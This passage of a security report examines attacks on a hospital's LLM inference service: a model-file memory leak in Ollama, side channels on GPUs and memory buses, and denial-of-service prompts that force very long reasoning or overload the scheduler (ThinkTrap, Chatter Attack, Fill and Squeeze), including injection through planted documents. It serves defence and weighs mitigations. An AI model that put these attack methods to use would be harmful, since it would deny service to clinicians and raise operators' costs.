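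Cyera also states that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, which contradicts The Hacker News. Cornelißen describes a likely source of the confusion. A normal installation accepts only local connections, but Ollama's published example for Docker, a system for running containers, opens the port to other machines. Docker also routes the traffic around a common Linux firewall, so an engineer who follows the example could expose a server without meaning to.

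Rapid7 saw signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers. On 55 of them, the list of models contained disguised paths to files such as password lists and cloud settings. The paths show which files the intruders wanted, but not whether they got them. The method also resembles an attack on an Ollama flaw from 2024, so the scan provides no evidence that anyone has used CVE-2026-7482.

Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama proposed a fix on 25 February. Version 0.17.1 checks the declared size against the actual data. But Ollama did not present the release as a security update, so many operators had no reason to install it quickly, according to @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026). Scanning tools use CVE numbers to find vulnerable software, and the flaw did not receive one until the end of April. The official description in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482*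 (2026) followed on 4 May.

CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes nearly the same mechanism under another number, CVE-2026-5757, and adds that the attacker may be able to write to memory as well as read it. On 22 April the centre wrote that it had been unable to reach Ollama's developers and that no patch was available. The two numbers may refer to one flaw that the developers had already fixed, or to two similar flaws. Operators are safer if they install the update and also restrict who can upload models, a restriction the centre recommends as an interim measure.

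The hospital's application only needs to send prompts to its inference server and receive answers, so whatever server software the hospital uses, its engineers can block model uploads from the application's network and allow outgoing connections only to approved addresses. Restricting outgoing connections would have prevented the last step of the Ollama attack even on a server without the update, as long as the attacker had no other way to retrieve the new model. Anyone whose server was open before the update should also replace the passwords and keys it held.

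### What encrypted memory still reveals

Clearing memory and checking sizes keep one program from reading another's data. Encryption protects the data even from someone who can read the memory directly, but it usually leaves the addresses readable because the memory chips use them to find the data. Someone observing the memory bus, the wires between the accelerator and its memory, can therefore see which addresses the accelerator uses, whether it reads or writes, how many bytes it moves and when.

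Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024), in *NeuroPlug*, analyse what this observer can learn. The attacker has the same kinds of access as in their earlier design, Seculator. She wants to discover the network's architecture, and she can run the model as often as she likes on inputs of her choice. She can use four signals:

- **Volume** is the number of bytes the accelerator moves, which reflects the size of a layer's input and output.
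- **Distance** is the amount of data that passes between writing a value and reading it back. It also indicates a layer's size.
- **Count** is the number of times the accelerator reads the same value. It can reveal how many separate outputs the accelerator computes from one input.
- **Time** is how long each part of the computation takes.

A small example shows how an observer could combine them. Suppose a network for images has two layers. Each layer takes a stack of grids, called channels, and applies filters, which are small blocks of weights. Every filter produces one output channel. The input is a colour picture of 32 × 32 points with three channels, each number takes one byte, and the accelerator moves each number only once. The observer sees this traffic:

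| Order | Encrypted traffic | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read from region A | 3,072 |
| 2 | Read from region B, which the accelerator never writes to | 432 |
| 3 | Write to region C | 16,384 |
| 4 | Read from region C | 16,384 |
| 5 | Read from region D, which the accelerator never writes to | 4,608 |
| 6 | Write to region E | 32,768 |

Region A is the size of the picture, since 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Regions B and D must hold weights, because the accelerator only reads weights while it runs the model. When the accelerator starts to read region C, which it has just filled, the first layer has ended and the second has begun.

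If the layers keep the picture's width and height, the observer can work out both layers' channel counts and filter sizes without decrypting any data. The first layer produces 16,384 / (32 × 32) = 16 channels. Each of its 16 filters covers three input channels, so each has 432 / (3 × 16) = 9 weights per channel and must be 3 × 3. The second layer produces 32,768 / (32 × 32) = 32 channels, and its filters have 4,608 / (16 × 32) = 9 weights per channel, so they must also be 3 × 3.

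She relied on some guesses. The 16,384 bytes could also be four channels of 64 × 64, but then the output grid would be larger than the picture and the filters would have to be 6 × 6. That would be unusual, so she tried the other answer first. A real accelerator moves data in pieces and may read the same piece several times, which makes the calculation longer but also gives the observer read counts to use in it.

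This attack recovers the architecture but not the weights or the picture. Knowing the architecture can help an attacker prepare membership inference or other attacks. The hospital's architecture is public anyway, but the assistant's KV cache grows by a fixed amount with every token. Anyone who could measure the encrypted writes would therefore learn the length of a patient's history. HBM is hard to observe inside the GPU's package, but some inference servers move part of the cache to host memory when HBM fills up, and the operator could measure that traffic much more easily.

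### Noise that an attacker can subtract

Earlier defences mostly added false traffic. If *X* is the true volume of a layer and *N* is the noise, the observer sees

*Y* = *X* + *N*.

The true volume stays the same on every run, so the observer can average out the variation over many runs. In one of Shrivastava and Sarangi's examples, the first layer of an image classifier called VGG16 has a true volume of 150,528, and the defence adds noise that averages 22,400. After many runs, the observer measures an average of 172,928. If the designers fixed the noise level in the hardware, an insider could disclose it, and the observer could subtract it to get the true volume. Shrivastava and Sarangi follow a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when attackers know everything about its design except the key.

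Attackers can recognise other kinds of false traffic. For example, if an accelerator writes dummy data and never reads it back, they can tell which writes were dummies. The researchers combined such methods with knowledge of how engineers usually size layers, and broke six published defences with at most 60,000 runs each. They estimate that this would take eight to ten hours on a real chip.

Their own defence, NeuroPlug, also compresses the data:

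*Y* = *CX* + *N*,

where *C* is the fraction of the data that remains after compression. It depends on the model and the input, so hardware designers don't know it in advance and can't leak it. Suppose the observer has removed all the noise and sees 100,000 bytes. Shrivastava and Sarangi found that compression typically makes such data between 1.5 and 40 times smaller, so the true volume could be anywhere from 150,000 to 4 million bytes.

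NeuroPlug packs the compressed data into blocks of equal size and takes the same time to process each one, which hides the layers' boundaries and timing. It also stores the noise settings with the encrypted model, so an owner who suspects a leak can change them.

The researchers calculate that an attacker facing NeuroPlug would still have about 10⁷⁰ possible versions of VGG16 to consider, and could check a guess only by training the whole network. That figure is for finding the exact architecture. An attacker who wants a model of similar quality might accept an approximate architecture, which could be much easier to find. In simulation, NeuroPlug ran about 15% faster than the closest competing defence because compression reduced the amount of data to move.

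The tests covered three small image classifiers and no language models. Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that large language models are poor targets for this attack because they have so many possible architectures. That is reasonable for a secret design, but it doesn't protect the hospital's model, whose architecture is public. No one has tested whether NeuroPlug could hide the length of a prompt on a data-centre GPU.

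### Neighbours on one GPU

A fellow tenant may be able to measure how another customer's work affects her own, though she normally can't watch the memory bus. One way is to use a shared cache, a small memory that keeps recently used data close to the arithmetic units. The attacker fills part of the cache with her own data, waits briefly and reads the data again. If the read is slow, someone else's data has displaced hers. Thousands of these measurements show when the other customer's program was busy, which can reflect the order of a model's layers.

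Besides caches, tenants share the memory bus, the arithmetic units and the networks inside the chip, and *PAGE404* (2026) lists earlier attacks through all three. Performance counters offer a more direct route. They keep running totals, such as the number of bytes a link has carried, that engineers use to make programs faster. If the totals include other customers' traffic, a tenant who can read them doesn't have to infer that traffic from delays.

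Information may also leak between tenants when each has a GPU to itself. *NVBleed* (Zhang and Marquez, 2025) found that the interconnect between NVIDIA GPUs leaked information through both counters and timing. In the first experiments, the attacker and the victim ran in the same virtual machine on linked GPUs. The attacker could identify which of 18 scientific and deep-learning applications the victim was running and recognise characters the victim was drawing in Blender, a 3D graphics program.

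The researchers then found the leak between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud, where an attack on Blender reached an F1 score above 88%. F1 combines precision and recall, like the measure McDonald and Bar Or used for encrypted chats. This is stronger evidence for the hospital than a laboratory result, because providers use virtual machines to keep customers apart. But the attack falls short of reading a prompt, since the attacker only recognised activity of a kind she had prepared for and recovered no weights or text.

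An attacker could do more damage through the link if they already had a program inside the hospital's system, perhaps in a compromised software library. That program could slow the link in a pattern that a partner on another GPU measures and decodes. Security researchers call this a covert channel. Zhang and Marquez sent over 70 kilobits a second this way, with an error rate of 4.78%. At that speed, if we ignore the errors, a 40-kilobyte patient history would take about five seconds to send, and the hospital's 140 gigabytes of weights about six months. Blocking the hospital's outgoing network connections would not stop either transfer, because the data never crosses the network.

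Zhang and Marquez suggest restricting access to the counters and giving programs a less precise clock. Each measure addresses one of the two sources of leakage, so a provider that only restricted the counters would still be vulnerable to the timing attack. A less precise clock may inconvenience customers who need accurate timing to tune their software.

### Partitions and whole machines

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU into up to seven instances, each with its own compute units and share of cache and memory. This should prevent most contention within the GPU, and NVIDIA advertises the isolation as complete. *PAGE404* disputes that claim for a newer class of chips that closely integrate a main processor and a GPU. It reports a leak between instances through page migration, in which the hardware moves blocks of data between the processor's memory and the GPU's. It also cites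 other work that bypassed MIG through memory and the links outside the GPU's cores, without administrator rights.

MIG can even make an attack harder to notice. Some proposed defences look for suspicious activity in the performance counters, but MIG gives each instance its own counters, which keeps tenants from reading each other's totals. *PAGE404* points out that a detector reading one instance's counters is therefore unlikely to see an attacker in another.

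These results show that information can cross the partition, but not that a neighbour can read a doctor's question. The attack through page migration also depends on a type of chip that the hospital may not be using, so the analyst should ask the provider for the exact chip model.

The hospital's main model needs four whole GPUs, so it is too large for a MIG instance. But the application probably also uses a small embedding model to search the patient records. That model would fit in an instance, and a provider might well put it there to save money. Since it processes the same records, it needs its own entry in the threat model.

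The following table compares the attacks by what the attacker needs and what she gains.

| Attack | Access required | What the attacker learned | Where researchers showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover local memory | An ordinary user's program on the same GPU | The user's answers and the identity of a public model | Laboratory computers |
| False size in a model file | A network connection to the server | Prompts, standing instructions and credentials | A test server |
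| Watching the memory bus | Control of the operating system or physical access | The architecture | Simulation |
| Measuring NVLink within a virtual machine | A program in the same virtual machine, with access to counters or precise timing | Which application was running | A system with several GPUs |
| Measuring NVLink between virtual machines | A virtual machine with a linked GPU | Activity in a graphics program | Google Cloud |

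The attacks that expose users' words exploit errors that vendors can fix by clearing memory or checking a size. Contention is harder to remove because it comes from sharing hardware, but the attacks demonstrated on shared links reveal much less. A hospital with limited time should begin with software updates and a written commitment to clear memory, then consider who else uses the same hardware.

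The hospital may share a machine with another customer even if it rents four whole GPUs, because many GPU servers hold eight GPUs joined by NVLink. If another customer rents the remaining four, the setup resembles the one Zhang and Marquez tested on Google Cloud. The hospital could pay for all eight and use the extra four as spare capacity, or ask the provider to turn off the links between different customers' GPUs and confirm this in writing.

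## How can an attacker make an AI service slow, unavailable or unaffordable?

If the hospital rents all eight GPUs in a server, only its own users compete for them. An attacker who steals a nurse's password can still send ordinary-looking questions that take minutes to answer, leaving doctors' requests waiting for GPU time or memory.

### Five ways to deny service

- **Traffic flood:** the attacker sends more requests than the network or the gateway can handle. The engineers see a sudden jump in the number of requests.
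- **Costly inputs:** the attacker sends a few requests that each make the model do far more work than normal. These energy-latency attacks use up GPU time although the number of requests looks ordinary.
- **Memory exhaustion:** the attacker keeps many long prompts or answers open at once, until the GPUs have no room for another KV cache. New requests then wait even if the GPUs could do more arithmetic.
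- **Crash:** the attacker sends an input that triggers a bug in the server software. One request may be enough, and every user loses the service at the same moment.
- **Cost exhaustion:** the attacker makes the service do useless work at the owner's expense. Answers arrive on time and the bill grows.

The right response depends on the attack. Extra GPUs help for a while against inputs that need heavy computation, but they do nothing against an attack that exploits a bug, and they make cost exhaustion worse. A filter that stops a flood of requests will let through ten questions that each need heavy computation. One attack can also turn into another. For example, long answers use up GPU time, then fill the memory, and may crash a server that handles full memory badly.

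### Why a short question can take minutes to answer

An image classifier does roughly the same arithmetic for every picture of a given size, but a language model's work depends mostly on the length of its answer. The model has to run once for each token, and it stops only when it produces an end marker or reaches the operator's limit. At about 12 milliseconds per token, the hospital's GPUs need six seconds for a 500-token answer and more than six minutes for one of 32,768 tokens, and the questions that produce them can be equally short.

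Hidden reasoning increases the imbalance. A doctor may see three lines of text after the model has generated thousands of tokens, and each hidden token takes as much GPU time and cache space as a visible one. The hospital's engineers have to count hidden tokens when they set limits, or an attacker can stay within the limit on visible text and still occupy the GPUs.

An attacker who uses her own account on a service that charges by the token has to pay for the long answers she provokes. The thief at the hospital doesn't pay, and neither does an outsider who hides a time-consuming problem in a referral letter for the assistant to read.

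### How a few requests fill a server

A simplified server that answers one request at a time shows how little an attacker may need. If a normal answer takes six seconds and seven requests arrive each minute, the server is busy for 42 seconds of every 60, a load of 70%.

Now suppose that a share *f* of the requests takes 20 times as long as normal, while the total number of requests stays the same. The average work per request grows by a factor of

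(1 − *f*) × 1 + *f* × 20 = 1 + 19*f*.

If *f* is 2%, the factor is 1.38 and the load is 0.70 × 1.38 = 96.6%. If *f* is 3%, the factor is 1.57 and the load is 109.9%, which is more than the server can handle. At seven requests a minute, 2% is about eight requests an hour and 3% is about thirteen.

Waiting times grow much faster than the load. If requests arrive at random and the server takes them in order, queueing theory gives the average wait as

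wait = λ × E[*S*²] / (2 × (1 − load)),

where λ is the number of arrivals per second and E[*S*²] is the average of the squared answering times. The wait is seven seconds without the attack and more than nine minutes when 2% of requests are costly. Squaring gives the rare two-minute answers a large weight, and the denominator shrinks as the load approaches 100%. At 3%, the server never catches up. About 66 seconds of work arrive every minute, so the queue grows by six seconds of work a minute until people give up or the engineers intervene.

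### What batching changes

Real inference servers process many requests at once. With continuous batching, the server removes finished requests after each token and admits waiting ones. A long answer then occupies one place in the batch instead of the whole machine, so the server can answer a doctor's short question while it is still generating the long answer.

In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how well this protects other users. They ran a model with eight billion weights on a single 48-gigabyte GPU, using vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, to process requests in batches of 16. Even when between half and three quarters of the requests came from an attack that makes the model repeat itself, normal users waited only 3–5.7% longer for their first token. The time between tokens rose by about 7%, or 5 milliseconds.

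They also derive an upper bound on the average delay that one attack request adds to a normal request's first token:

added wait ≤ prefill time of the attack request / batch size.

With a prefill of 100 milliseconds and a batch of 16, that is about 6 milliseconds. The formula doesn't include the length of the attacker's answer, so a published attack that makes a model write ten times as much may barely affect anyone else.

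The bound holds only while the server has free memory and its load stays below 1 − 1/*B*, where *B* is the batch size. For a batch of 16, the threshold is 93.75%. Batching lets a server do more work and spreads delays more evenly, but it can't help once requests need more capacity than a full batch provides. The load calculation still applies, with the full batch's capacity in place of the single server's.

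### When memory runs out first

Memory is often the limit for long requests. The hospital's model needs 320 KiB of KV cache for each token, so a request with 32,768 tokens occupies 10 GiB. The hospital's four GPUs have about 168 GiB left after loading the weights, so they can hold 16 such requests at once, and a seventeenth has to wait.

A long prompt takes up memory almost immediately, during prefill. A long answer takes up memory gradually, using on average about half of its final amount, so an attacker who relies on long answers needs roughly twice as many requests as one who relies on long prompts. She doesn't have to send them quickly, because each one stays in memory for more than six minutes.

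A full cache also slows every user's answer. For each new token, the GPUs read the weights and the caches of all running requests:

time per token ≈ (weights + caches in use) / memory bandwidth.

The hospital's GPUs together read 12 terabytes a second. Generating a token therefore takes 12 milliseconds when they read only the 140 gigabytes of weights, and 27 milliseconds when they also read 180 gigabytes of cache. Wang and colleagues observed the same relationship on their own GPU, where the program that reads the cache took longer as the cache filled, but the other programs they profiled did not.

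### From sponge examples to endless reasoning

Research on inputs that make models use excessive computation began with models other than chatbots. *Sponge Examples* (2021) was among the first papers to show that an attacker could search for inputs that greatly increase a neural network's energy use and response time. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method increased activity inside the network and suited translation models better than today's chatbots. Later researchers slowed down image captioning and the object detection that self-driving cars use.

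Attacks on language models concentrated on the end marker, the token that ends an answer. Engorgio, for example, searches for prompts that make this marker unlikely, so that the model keeps writing. Miao and colleagues see a weakness in this approach because a model chooses its tokens partly at random, and one unexpected token can lead it from a long answer back to a normal one.

OverThink (2025) exploits a model's reasoning by inserting an open-ended or difficult problem into its input. The attack needs no access to the model's weights. Miao and colleagues tried four versions of it on three models, and the answers ranged from about half to seven times their normal length. They were comparing OverThink with their own attack, so OverThink's inventors might have obtained better results.

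Short prompts can be enough to make a model produce very long outputs. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested two automatic methods of searching for such prompts on Microsoft's small Phi-3 model. The methods required query access and knowledge of how the model splits text into tokens. The better method produced outputs that averaged 2.7 times the model's context window, the amount of text it can normally take into account, and 46% of its trials ran until they hit the experiment's limit. These tests had the model continue raw text, and a chatbot trained to finish its answers may stop sooner.

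In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight models, including commercial ones from Google and OpenAI. Their program changes a prompt, measures only the length of the answer, and keeps the changes that lengthen it. For four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, a search using only 10,000 tokens found a prompt whose answer reached the experiment's limit of 4,096 tokens. The search cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1, 10 cents for Gemini and 44 cents for the OpenAI model.

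The prompts that Li and colleagues prepared on a small Llama model worked poorly on other Llama models, which produced fewer than 800 tokens in response. They worked much better on models trained on the same DeepSeek data. The extra training may therefore matter more than the original model. If so, the hospital should test its own finished assistant rather than rely on results for the public model.

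*Chatter Attack* exploits a model's tendency to check its reasoning. The attacker searches for text that makes the model begin its answer with a phrase expressing doubt, keep referring back to that phrase, and remain uncertain about each next word. The model then repeatedly reconsiders its answer. The table shows the average answer length in tokens for the same set of primary-school maths problems.

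| Model | How the researchers prepared the attack | Normal | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7b | With full access to the model | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | With full access to the model | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 times |
| QwQ-32b | With full access to the model | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Without access to the weights | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 times |
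| OpenAI's o3 | On another model | 363 | 798 | 2.2 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | On another model | 854 | 1,060 | 1.2 times |

When the attacker had no access to the weights, the increase on the smallest model was 18.5 times. This version of the attack still scores candidate prompts by how probable certain phrases are, so it seems to need a service that returns probabilities. The hospital's gateway doesn't return them, but *ThinkTrap* would still work there because it needs only the length of the answer.

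The multiples can mislead an engineer planning capacity, because the extra load depends on the number of tokens added. On difficult computing tasks, the attack lengthened DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers only 2.6 times, but that added more than 9,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 2,600 for the maths problems. Long reasoning can also reduce accuracy. On a harder set of maths problems, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because it reached the output limit before giving a result.

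### Do long answers slow down other users?

Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to harm a modern service should target the scheduler rather than lengthen answers. The scheduler is the part of the inference server that decides which request runs next. Their attack, Fill and Squeeze, begins by filling the KV cache. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue doesn't fit into memory, the shorter ones behind it have to wait too, even if they would fit.

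The attacker then adds just enough work to push memory over its limit. The server has to evict a running request, usually the newest, and recompute its cache later. For the price of a few more tokens, the attacker makes the server repeat a whole prefill. She can estimate how full the memory is from how fast her own tokens arrive, if she has practised on similar hardware.

The table gives the average number of seconds normal users waited for their first token. LoopLLM makes a model repeat itself, and ExtendAttack makes it reason for longer.

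| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ordinary text | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

The Engorgio results support their argument, because thousands of attack requests left the wait almost unchanged, but the ExtendAttack results do not. ExtendAttack ignores the scheduler, yet it raised the wait on the DeepSeek model from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds, a longer wait than Fill and Squeeze caused with ordinary text. It also forced the server to evict requests 773 times, compared with none for Engorgio, which shows that it had filled the memory even though it was not designed to.

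Averages also hide the worst cases. LoopLLM added only a few per cent to the wait in the batching test, but under the same attack in the main comparison on Qwen3-8B, one normal request in a hundred waited about 58 seconds or longer. A better conclusion is that long answers do little harm to other users while memory has room, but a great deal once it is full. Fill and Squeeze is a cheaper and usually more effective way to fill memory.

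The service test by Miao and colleagues fits this explanation. When 10% of the requests to a vLLM server were attacks, the number of requests running at once rose from about 2 to 17, and generation slowed from 79 to 60 tokens a second. They say the wait for the first token became two to three times as long, but in their comparison of defences it rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which a user wouldn't notice. The cache was only 17% full in that comparison. They saw severe congestion when they raised the share of attacks further.

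Li and colleagues report much worse damage from sending ten attack prompts a minute to an eight-billion-parameter model running on four consumer graphics cards. After about 80 prompts, the memory ran out, and many requests failed or timed out. A 256-token output limit did not prevent the slowdown, but a 128-token limit did.

That result probably has more to do with the server than with output limits. Ten 256-token answers a minute come to about 43 tokens a second. If that slowed the service, it had very little capacity. The hospital's GPUs could produce about 1,300 tokens a second with 16 requests in a batch, so the same attack would take up roughly 3% of their capacity.

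More hardware makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. Wang and colleagues kept the attack constant and spread the model over more GPUs. The delay fell sharply between two GPUs and four, and eight were enough to neutralise the attack. Using the hospital's four spare GPUs would increase the room for caches from 180 to 500 gigabytes, but an attacker could respond by sending more requests or waiting for a busy hour. In a test with recorded traffic patterns, ordinary users had already filled part of the memory at busy times, and the attack cost 40% less.

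### When the harm appears on the bill

An attacker can run up a service's costs without overloading its servers. OWASP lists this cost exhaustion under Unbounded Consumption, together with outages. Suppose the hospital bought its answers from an outside company at $10 per million output tokens, the price that Li and colleagues list for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A 500-token answer would cost half a cent and a 32,768-token answer 33 cents. An attacker who triggered ten of the long answers a minute would add about $4,700 a day to the hospital's bill. The doctors' questions would still get prompt answers, because the outside company has plenty of GPUs.

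An attack that runs up usage costs works only if someone other than the attacker pays. A customer who buys a million useless tokens with her own money mostly harms herself, and the provider earns some revenue. The dangerous cases are stolen accounts, free trials, fixed-price subscriptions, and documents that carry the attack into another person's request. Miao and colleagues mention contaminated documents and code repositories, as well as dishonest resellers between the customer and the model, who could lengthen answers on purpose.

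If the hospital lets the provider add GPUs automatically, it should also set a maximum number. Otherwise, the bill is limited only by how many machines the provider has available.

### What limits achieve and whom they hurt

Miao and colleagues tested common defences on a simulated service. Nine tenths of the traffic came from 200 ordinary accounts, and the attacker had 20 accounts spread over five network addresses.

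| Setting | Requests running | Wait for first token (milliseconds) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22.4 | 78.8 |
| Attack without defences | 17.4 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| At most 8,192 tokens per answer | 6.2 | 30.0 | 71.3 |
| Limit on each user's requests and tokens per minute | 16.4 | 42.9 | 56.0 |
| Spending cap, attacker uses one account | 13.2 | 33.3 | 64.5 |
| Spending cap, attacker changes accounts | 15.6 | 53.8 | 45.8 |
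| Priority for accounts with a good record | 15.6 | 27.0 | 56.3 |
| Stopping suspicious answers early | 26.0 | 68.0 | 44.2 |

The researchers correctly conclude that no defence removes the threat, but some of the results are better than that suggests. Giving trusted accounts priority hardly reduced the number of running requests, but it brought the wait for the first token most of the way back to normal. For an operator who cares how long doctors wait, that is a partial success. With early stopping, more requests were running than without any defence. The researchers explain that other attack requests used the freed capacity, but this doesn't explain the increase. The table has one figure per setting and no ranges, so small differences may be due to chance.

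**Token budgets** are the most direct remedy for long answers. With a limit of 8,192 tokens for prompt, reasoning and answer together, a request at the hospital could occupy at most 2.5 GiB of the cache, and an attacker would need 67 requests instead of 16 to fill it. But a patient history of 10,000 tokens would no longer fit. A separate budget for each task is more practical, for example a long prompt and a short answer for checking a drug, and a short prompt and a long answer for drafting a discharge letter. If a budget cuts off the model's reasoning, the assistant should report that it did not finish, because a doctor may mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

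**Limits on requests per minute** do little against an attacker who sends few requests. They remain useful against floods.

**Spending caps** limit the bill to a known amount but can cause an outage. If the whole hospital shares one cap, a thief can use it up by noon and leave the doctors without an assistant until the next day. A cap on each account limits the damage to the nurse whose password the thief stole. The hospital could also set an alarm at half the expected daily cost and let a named person raise the overall cap at any hour. Switching accounts weakened the caps in the test, but it would be harder at the hospital, where each account belongs to a member of staff and the thief would need to steal another password for each switch.

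**Admission control** means that the server checks whether it has room for a request before starting it. The safest version reserves memory for the longest answer that the budget allows. Most answers are much shorter, so the server turns people away while memory is still unused. Wang and colleagues recommend limiting how much cache any one person or organisation can hold, with the limit set below the level at which the server fills up. They stress that the limit has to apply to the person or organisation behind the accounts, because an attacker can otherwise divide the work among several accounts. Letting small requests pass a large one that doesn't fit would also remove most of the blocking that Fill and Squeeze causes, though the large request may wait a long time.

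**Fair scheduling** divides GPU time among requests. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that gives each request a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, then moves it behind the others. The server had eight accelerators and ran a model with 70 billion weights, like the hospital's. With the scheduler, it withstood ten attack prompts a minute from a single user. A filter that looked for repeated phrases failed after several tens of prompts because the long answers repeated the same ideas in different words.

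Fair scheduling slowed long tasks from legitimate users. A report of 8,192 tokens needs eight turns, so it goes back to the queue seven times. Several attackers together could still congest the scheduler. Taking turns shares computing time but not memory. A paused request needs its cache when it resumes, so the server has to keep the cache in GPU memory, move it to host memory or recompute it. Fair scheduling therefore works best together with a limit on memory use.

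Monitoring can help engineers find the account responsible, but it usually detects the attack too late to stop the request in progress. In tests by Miao and colleagues, a second language model that checked for excessive reasoning missed up to 65.6% of the attack answers. It checked each answer only after the first model had finished writing it, by which time the attack had typically used 10,000 to 15,000 tokens.

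Some doctors' ordinary requests will regularly look like attacks. An oncologist who wants twelve years of treatment summarised has to send a very long prompt and may need a long answer. If each user could hold a tenth of the cache, her limit would be about 55,000 tokens, which a few patients' histories would exceed. The hospital could give her department a larger share, or run such summaries overnight when few others need the GPUs. But a larger share would make an oncologist's password more valuable to a thief, so the engineers should require a second proof of identity for those accounts.

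## Why does confidential computing promise secrecy but not availability?

Quotas and fair scheduling help the hospital's doctors only while the cloud provider runs the hospital's software as agreed. A hostile administrator, or an intruder using the administrator's account, could read patient data in the machine's memory or switch the machine off. Confidential computing places the software in a hardware-protected trusted execution environment (TEE), which can keep the data secret from either attacker but can't stop them from switching the machine off.

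### The attacker and the trusted parts

NVIDIA has published few details of how its GPUs do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the design from NVIDIA's patents, its open-source driver and experiments on an H100, a GPU of the Hopper generation. (They are not the Gu and colleagues who tested prompt caches.)

In this threat model, the attacker controls the host's start-up firmware, operating system, hypervisor and other devices. She can read host memory and watch or change traffic on PCIe. She can also load different firmware onto the GPU, assign it to another customer or pull it out of its slot. The threat model excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the GPU's package to probe its HBM.

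The hospital has to trust the processor, the GPU and everything inside its own virtual machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that with Intel's technology, TDX, this includes a whole operating system. A TEE therefore doesn't protect against bugs in the hospital's own software. If the hospital's inference server had a flaw like the one in Ollama, a stranger could still use it to read prompts.

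### How a request stays secret

Suppose the hospital runs a small model on one H100. The protection works as follows:

1. **Confidential virtual machine.** The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both work this way.
2. **Secure boot.** Small processors on the GPU start one after another, and each piece of firmware must carry a valid NVIDIA signature before it runs.
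3. **Key exchange.** NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, for different kinds of traffic.
4. **Firewall.** The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and from most of its control registers, the settings through which administrators normally manage it. When Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the register space, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and the researchers want NVIDIA to explain what they do.
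5. **Attestation.** The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA built into the chip. Software in the virtual machine checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA has not revoked them, and that the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values. The processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine. The hospital should send the key to its weights only after both reports pass.
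6. **Encrypted transfer.** The doctor's question arrives over a TLS connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the prompt and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of host memory that both can reach. The GPU copies it across PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into protected HBM. The answer returns the same way. A counter changes with every message, so an attacker can't pass off an old message as a new one.

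Gu and colleagues had to infer some of the last step because prompts and weights pass through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, and parts of CUDA are closed-source. They could see CUDA fetch the right keys and call encryption functions, but they couldn't see everything it did with the data.

Gu and colleagues also found leaks in the parts they could observe. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves their headers and queue positions readable. The host can therefore follow the GPU's activity, and may be able to make it repeat, reorder or skip commands. The time taken by larger transfers also reveals something about their size. The researchers reported these leaks to NVIDIA. None of them exposed the text of a prompt, but the GPU's confidential mode doesn't reliably hide when the assistant is busy.

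### Why the host can always stop the service

Gu and colleagues state that confidential computing on processors and GPUs does not address availability, and that an attacker who controls the host can deny service at will. This is consistent with NVIDIA's product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, where the company promises to preserve the confidentiality and integrity of models on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs.

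The next table applies the six steps to things a hostile operator might do.

| Operator's action | Can she read the data? | What happens to the service? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the virtual machine's memory | No, she gets encrypted bytes | It continues |
| Alters a message on PCIe | No | The GPU rejects the message and the request fails |
| Loads altered firmware onto the GPU | No | The GPU does not start in a trusted state |
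| Gives the virtual machine little processor time | No | It slows down or stops |
| Detaches the GPU or cuts the power | No | It stops |

Encryption works without the operator's cooperation. Once the processor has encrypted a page of memory, anyone who copies it without the key can't read it, whatever else they control. Availability, however, requires the operator to keep doing things that cryptography can't enforce, such as supplying electricity, giving processor time to the virtual machine and forwarding its network traffic.

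A chip designer could partly limit the operator's control, for example by guaranteeing each virtual machine a share of processor time, but the operator could still cut the electricity. Providers also have good reasons to refuse such a chip, because they need to be able to stop customers who no longer pay or whose software attacks others.

Protecting integrity even gives the operator another way to interrupt the service. If the operator tampers with a message, the GPU can detect the change but can't recover the original, so it has to reject the message. Rejecting it is safer than giving a doctor an altered dose, but it still leaves her without an answer.

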